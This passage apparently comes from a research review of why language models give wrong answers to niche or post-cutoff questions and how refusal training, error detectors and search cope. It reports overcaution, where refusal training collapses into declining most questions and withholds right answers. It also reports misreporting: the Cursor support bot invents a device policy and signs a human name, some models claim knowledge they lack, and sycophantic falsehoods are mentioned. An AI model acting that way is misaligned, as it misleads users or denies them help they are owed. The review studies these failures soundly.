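|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

These models are old, but the pattern is very regular. Larger models improved most on functions of medium and low frequency, and even GPT-4o failed on most of the rare ones. The counts are most meaningful for StarCoder2, which was trained on The Stack v2, and are only a guess at what GPT-4o's training data contained.

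To test whether missing knowledge was the problem, Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B the name of the correct function and a list of its arguments. Its share of valid calls rose from 42% to 87% across all tasks, so the model could usually write a valid call once it had this information. Documentation for the wrong function made the results worse, and valid calls to common functions fell from 84% to 67% when the search found the right documentation only half of the time.

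The rarest group in CloudAPIBench mixes old functions that few people use with ones that Amazon had just released. Newer tests focus on how software libraries change over time. Developers may rename a function or alter its arguments from one version to the next. Years of public code then use the old form and hardly any uses the new one, so a model may write code that was correct for an earlier version.

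*LibEvoBench* (2026) covers more than 16,000 Python interfaces across 29 library versions and marks which interfaces stayed the same. Its examples come from public projects that specify the library version they use. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, which runs a model's code with both older and newer versions of the same library. This can detect functions that still exist but now behave differently, which a check of names would miss. The paper also cites Kuhar and colleagues' finding that documentation for the right version can improve models' results.

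*Generative Compilation* (2026) tests models on interfaces that changed after their cutoff. It uses 30 small projects that need a changed interface, drawn from the 100 most downloaded Rust packages with a recent new version. Because these packages are all popular, the test separates newness from obscurity better than CloudAPIBench does. But with only 30 projects, a model's measured success rate could be off by as much as 18 percentage points.

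### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer questions about anything after its cutoff, but it doesn't learn its cutoff directly from pretraining. Documents written before the cutoff can't describe a model that didn't exist yet, though they may describe older models with earlier cutoffs. Developers can state the date in post-training or in the prompt, but it is only a rough guide to what the model has learned. People keep writing about a given month for years afterwards, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff.

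*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can be up to a few months later than the stated one. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a model may state a cutoff earlier than its real one and still make up events from long after its training ended.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they claim to know, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. One question is about the inflation rate in June 2023, with 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4% as the options. A second version lists each value twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once as a guess. The researchers measured knowledge without the numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would get about 27% of the remaining facts right.

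One study placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level. For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. For Llama 3.3 70B it was the second quarter of 2021, although Meta states a cutoff of December 2023. Llama still often claimed knowledge of periods up to early 2023, seven quarters after the point where its accuracy had dropped to about chance.

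The table divides the facts at the measured end of each model's knowledge:

| Model | Earlier facts: "I do not know" | Right on those anyway | Later facts: "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 31% | 78% |

Three of the four models almost never claimed to know a fact from after their knowledge ended. The fourth, Llama, claimed to know 22% of these later facts, and this kind of false confidence leads to confabulation. Two smaller Qwen models were worse, claiming to know about 70% of all the facts but getting little more than a third right. GPT-5, by contrast, denied knowing many earlier facts that it could pick out correctly, though some of these denials may be justified because recognizing the right value among four is easier than producing it.

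The claims also depended on the prompt's wording. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before the event, its claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. The exact boundaries are also uncertain, since a different threshold widened GPT-4o's gap between knowledge and claims from one quarter to six quarters.

I suspect these results overstate how well the better models would handle product questions. Every test question named a month and explicitly gave the model the option of saying it didn't know. Someone who asks about a pair of headphones usually doesn't give a date or mention that option, so the model has to infer from the name alone that the product is newer than its training data.

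### Air Canada and Cursor

Two disputes over company policies are standard examples of chatbots making things up, but the cause is much clearer in one dispute than in the other.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for a flight after his grandmother's death. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site stating that the policy didn't cover trips already taken. Air Canada refused him a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees.

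The decision doesn't establish that a language model made up the policy. The tribunal noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. An older kind of chatbot, which replies with text written by employees, could have made the same error if that text was wrong or out of date. The correct rule was also public and one click away.

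In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and a reply signed "Sam" said that a subscription covered only one device as a security feature. Several users announced that they were cancelling. In the Reddit thread where users had complained, the company then said that no such policy existed, that the reply had come from an AI support bot, and that the company was investigating whether a recent change to the security of login sessions had caused the logouts. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, later apologized on Hacker News.

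Limits on the number of devices are common in software subscriptions, so the bot may have invented the rule by explaining an unfamiliar problem with a familiar policy. This is a guess, because the company didn't publish the bot's instructions or say which of its documents the bot could read. Even complete documentation might not have prevented the error. Companies seldom list the rules they don't have, so the bot would have had to infer that there was no device limit from the fact that the documents didn't mention one.

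## Whether refusal training, error detectors and web search work on unfamiliar questions

Developers can train a model to decline questions it can't answer, add a detector that flags doubtful answers, or let the model search the web. They usually build refusal training and detectors with questions whose answers they already know, and those questions may not resemble the ones people ask later. Each remedy can also reduce the number of correct answers users get, so a low error rate is weak evidence that a remedy works unless we also know the share of correct answers withheld.

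### Early evidence that confidence transfers badly

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half the test questions were familiar and half came from another source, such as news or trivia. The simplest rule, declining whenever the model's probability for its best answer fell below a cutoff, worked poorly because the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions and declined too few of them. A calibrator, a small separate program that predicted errors from the model's probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer, did better. It did best when its training included some unfamiliar questions, even if those came from a different source than the test questions.

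The researchers measured how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of the given answers correct. A perfect detector could answer 74.9% or 66.6%. Both figures imply that the model had the right answer to about 60% of all questions (0.749 × 0.8 ≈ 0.666 × 0.9 ≈ 0.60), so we can calculate the share of right answers that each method withheld:

| Method | Answered, at 80% accuracy | Right answers withheld | Answered, at 90% accuracy | Right answers withheld |
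|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48% | 36% | 21% | 68% |
| Calibrator, familiar questions only | 54% | 28% | 27% | 60% |
| Calibrator, some unfamiliar questions | 56% | 25% | 29% | 56% |

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict its chance of answering a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the predictions separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. Transfer to other tasks was uneven, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage.

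Outside trivia, the model was mostly underconfident, whereas Kamath and colleagues had found overconfidence. A developer therefore can't just lower every confidence score on unfamiliar questions. Training on more varied tasks raised the AUROC on word problems to 0.752, but the model then became overconfident on them.

Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether the predictions reflected what a particular model had learned or just how hard a question was. They compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The model that was right predicted a higher chance of success than the other, but only by about six percentage points. A question's general difficulty helps predict whether a model will answer correctly, but it can't be used to tell which obscure facts that model learned.

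### Training a model to decline

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of refusal training in *R-Tuning*. They asked the base model the training questions, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the base model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the answers marked "I am unsure" with an expression of ignorance.

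The R-Tuning paper called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. The researchers trained models on half the subjects in a data set, then measured how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones on the other half. With the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 to 13 points on the unseen subjects. With the two smaller models, the difference ranged from −3.5 to +2.3 points. The paper's accuracy figures leave out the questions a model declined, so they don't show how many right answers it withheld.

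#### KARL

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, use reinforcement learning instead and keep checking what the model can answer as it changes. The model writes several responses to each training question, and the reward depends on whether any of them is right:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one response is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No response is right | n/a | −1 | +1 |

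Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and tested it on TriviaQA, BioASQ's biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge's multiple-choice science questions. The table includes a version trained on Natural Questions with a reward only for right answers.

| Right / wrong | Before training | Reward for right answers only | KARL | Declined by KARL |
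|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (familiar) | 38.7% / 55.3% | 56.3% / 43.7% | 42.7% / 16.7% | 40.6% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% / 27.1% | 76.8% / 23.2% | 67.9% / 8.6% | 23.5% |
| BioASQ | 55.8% / 43.9% | 66.0% / 34.0% | 57.7% / 9.5% | 32.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7% / 18.0% | 82.4% / 17.6% | 80.0% / 10.9% | 9.1% |

Gao and colleagues emphasize that KARL reduced errors on Natural Questions while raising accuracy by four points. But training with a reward only for right answers raised accuracy by almost 18 points, so learning to decline lowered accuracy by 13.6 points compared with that training. On the unfamiliar sets, the loss was 8.9 points for TriviaQA, 8.3 for BioASQ and 2.4 for ARC-Challenge. For each right answer lost, KARL avoided 2.0 wrong ones on Natural Questions, 1.6 on TriviaQA, 3.0 on BioASQ and 2.8 on ARC-Challenge, so the tradeoff was about as favorable on unfamiliar questions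 as on familiar ones.

This is good evidence that refusals can carry over to new subjects and formats. It is weaker evidence about niche questions, because the model started out better at all three unfamiliar sets than at the familiar one. The results were also less impressive with Qwen2.5 7B. On ARC-Challenge, KARL only cut that model's wrong answers from 11.1% to 10.5%. A simpler reward also did better on the paper's combined score, contrary to the paper's claim that KARL scored highest everywhere.

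Gao and colleagues also reran a version of R-Tuning that replaced uncertain answers with "I don't know". After this training, Llama declined 87.8% of the questions on ARC-Challenge and got 10.3% right, down from 81.7% before.

#### How training collapses into refusal

A simpler reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues found that this can lead a model into an "abstention trap". Their training method compares each response with the others to the same question. If seven of eight responses are wrong and the other is "I don't know", the average reward is −0.875, so the refusal scores above average and training makes refusals more likely. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and refusals are much more common than groups that contain both a refusal and a right answer.

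A smaller penalty for errors wouldn't help, because the method divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The refusal scores about +2.6 whether a wrong answer loses one point or a tenth of a point. As the model declines more often, it produces fewer right answers to learn from. Once it declines everything, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. This happened to Llama at a batch size of 64.

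KARL avoids the trap by rewarding only right answers on half of the questions in its first training stage, so that refusals and errors both score zero. When Gao and colleagues used that reward for all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped refusing altogether. It did not start again in the second stage, because training can reinforce a refusal only if the model produces one.

KARL's test of what a model can answer also counts lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random eight times on a four-option question has a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of being right at least once, and KARL would then penalize it for declining to answer. Luck matters little on open questions, but a learned correlation could also make a model right without knowing the answer. For example, a model that infers birthplaces from surnames would often be right in training, and rewarding those answers would train it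 to give birthplaces for people it knows nothing else about.

### Measuring the spread of answers

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, needs no examples of right and wrong answers. The software samples several answers to a question, and a language model decides which ones mean the same thing. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c, then

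semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Their tests used ten answers per question, but the four they print for each example are enough to illustrate the calculation:

| Question | Meanings among four answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which European country has fado as its national music? | Portugal, four times | 0 |
| When was BSkyB's digital service launched? | "1998" twice, "1 October 1998" twice | 0.69 |
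| What is the function of the STARD10 protein? | Four different functions | 1.39 |

The second question shows that the method can withhold a correct answer. The full date and the year are both correct, but the software treats them as different meanings because the year alone doesn't imply the full date.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. A classifier trained on the models' internal states averaged 0.687, and did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. Farquhar and colleagues also tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online. In these biographies, semantic entropy predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

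AUROC doesn't directly give the number of right answers withheld, but we can estimate it by assuming that the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A developer who wants to block 80% of the wrong answers then has to withhold the following share of the right ones:

| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers withheld | 80% | 69% | 54% | 36% | 17% |

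At semantic entropy's 0.790, the cost is about 38%.

Semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model repeats. In the surname example with ρ = 0.9, the model answers with the favored city about 90% of the time, including for people born elsewhere. With ten sampled answers, there is a 74% chance that at least nine give that city, in which case the entropy is at most 0.33. That is lower than the score for the two correct BSkyB dates, so any cutoff that blocked these errors would also block that correct answer.

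### Reading the model's internal state

A probe might catch some of the errors that semantic entropy misses, because it predicts whether an answer is wrong from the model's internal activity rather than from disagreement between answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes work best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. For one Mistral model on TriviaQA, probing these tokens gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the last token.

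Most probes trained on one of ten data sets and tested on the others did better than chance, but they rarely did better than a score based only on the model's output probabilities. Those that beat this score were mainly trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts about films and answering trivia.

Two choices made these transfer results look better than a user could expect. Orgad and colleagues picked the layer and token that worked best on the test data set. They also counted a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because they considered its signal reversed, but a developer facing unfamiliar questions wouldn't know to reverse it.

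Probes were also worse at detecting repeated errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognize different patterns in the answers. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Probes are therefore least reliable on the errors that semantic entropy misses. A probe was also among the detectors that got worse as surnames became more predictive.

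#### What a detector learns instead of truth

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a spurious correlation behind some detectors' good scores. RAGTruth, a common test, combines question answering, summarization and turning structured data into prose. LLaMA 2 7B made errors in 86% of its responses to the data task and in about half of its responses to the other two. A rule that flagged every response to the data task, without examining the answer, had an AUROC of 0.712, close to the 0.732 of ReDeEP, a leading detector. Within individual tasks, ReDeEP's AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.64.

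A simple linear probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.795 on RAGTruth and 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. By the estimate above, at an AUROC of 0.514, blocking 80% of the wrong answers would also block almost 80% of the right ones.

#### Better transfer in newer work

Several newer probes lose much less on unfamiliar data sets. *TriLens* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.907 on the data set used for training and 0.848 on others, with none of the 12 transfers below 0.79. It measured 0.738 for *ICR Probe* (2025), an older method whose paper reported at least 0.66 on every unseen data set. *DRIFT* (2026) mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.93 when its detector could use both the question and the answer. It also chose the layer in advance, which avoids one of the problems with the earlier test.

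These results don't all conflict with the failures, because the tests involved different amounts of change. The *TriLens* data sets include TriviaQA, SQuAD 2.0 and HaluEval, which all contain factual questions. The policy that Nguyen and colleagues built on the commit-abstain circuit carried over to two new data sets, but those also contained short questions. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that neither its new probe nor a linear one transferred robustly between three data sets, and suggests this was because the data sets had different answer formats and kinds of error.

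Changing the model or the prompt seems to matter less. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the scores of probes trained on one model's text usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when the probes checked another model's text. *HACK* (2025) found differences of less than 5% between prompt settings for errors that models made despite having the right information. The kind of falsehood matters more. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred well among five types of true and false statement but failed to detect sycophantic falsehoods, such as those a model might produce to agree with a confident user.

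For niche questions, the important change is from well-known subjects to obscure ones. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this change. On questions about named entities or questions within a conversation, probes trained on trivia scored 5 to 16 points lower than probes trained for those tests. A better test would train a probe on famous subjects and keep the wording of the questions fixed, varying only how obscure the test subjects are.

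A detector that ranks answers well still needs a cutoff to decide which ones to block. AUROC doesn't measure whether the cutoff works, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises on unfamiliar questions, the order can stay perfect while the old cutoff blocks every answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another data set, but warns that the default cutoff doesn't carry over and that each deployment may have to set its own. To set one, a developer needs unfamiliar questions with answers already marked right or wrong.

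### What search changes

A successful search supplies the missing fact, which lowers u in the formula for wrong answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that a system with retrieval can decline more safely when it finds no evidence.

A retrieved source can also change the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly, which rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. They had trained it to make these predictions only for questions without a source, so this ability did transfer to questions with one.

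For a search to supply the answer, the model has to choose to search, find a source that contains the answer, and report it correctly. If these happen with probabilities s, f and r, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of success is

s · f · r

With s = 0.9, f = 0.5 and r = 0.9, it is about 41%. Reading sources more accurately doesn't help when the search fails to find the right one.

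Each step can fail on a niche question for a different reason:

- A model may not search if it is confident in a wrong answer. An unfamiliar protein may prompt a search, while a new phone with a familiar name may not.
- A search engine may return a better-known subject with a similar name, or nothing useful. The answer may be in a paper behind a paywall or in a PDF that the model can't open.
- The model may misstate a source even after finding the right one. In the RAGTruth results that Dubanowska and colleagues report, human raters found hallucinations in 52% of Llama 3 8B's answers to questions and 22% of its summaries, although the source text was in the prompt.

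Llama 3 8B is an old and small model, but HalluHard and the tests of legal research tools found misreported sources too.

#### When the source is wrong

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested what happens when the prompt contains misleading text. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage and with the false one.

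Models answered most questions correctly when given a correct passage and incorrectly when given a false one. Some questions were ones that a model had mostly answered correctly from memory but mostly got wrong with the false passage. On these, its measured uncertainty was lower with the false passage than when it had answered correctly from memory, even though the passage contradicted what it had learned. A detector that relies on uncertainty would therefore miss many of these errors.

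Their measure of uncertainty depends on the absolute size of the logits, which is a weakness because adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But their opening example also holds for the gap between the top two logits, which such a shift doesn't affect. Qwen's top logit led the next by about 5 points when the model was asked who the US president is without any context, and by about 13 points when the prompt stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election.

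Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to detect wrong answers. These often beat simpler confidence scores, but only slightly on TriviaQA, where the best probe for Gemma had an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.806 for average token probability. The published comparison doesn't include questions with misleading passages, where confidence is most misleading, so it doesn't show how well the probes work on them.

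#### Answers lost to search

Search can reduce the number of right answers in two ways. A false source can lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly from memory, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. If developers allow only answers that a retrieved source supports, the system can also withhold right answers that the model could have given from memory. For example, if search fails on 30% of questions and the model could have answered 40% of those correctly from memory, the rule withholds right answers to 12% of all questions. Ask Practical Law AI rarely gave a complete answer, and may have lost right answers in a similar way.

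Developers could instead let the model fall back on memory when a search fails, but it must then decide whether to answer, just as it would without search. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies refusal training to models with retrieval. One of its methods adds retrieved text to the training prompts and teaches the model to decline when it still can't answer. The model then has to judge the source as well as its own knowledge, and on a niche subject it may find only one source.
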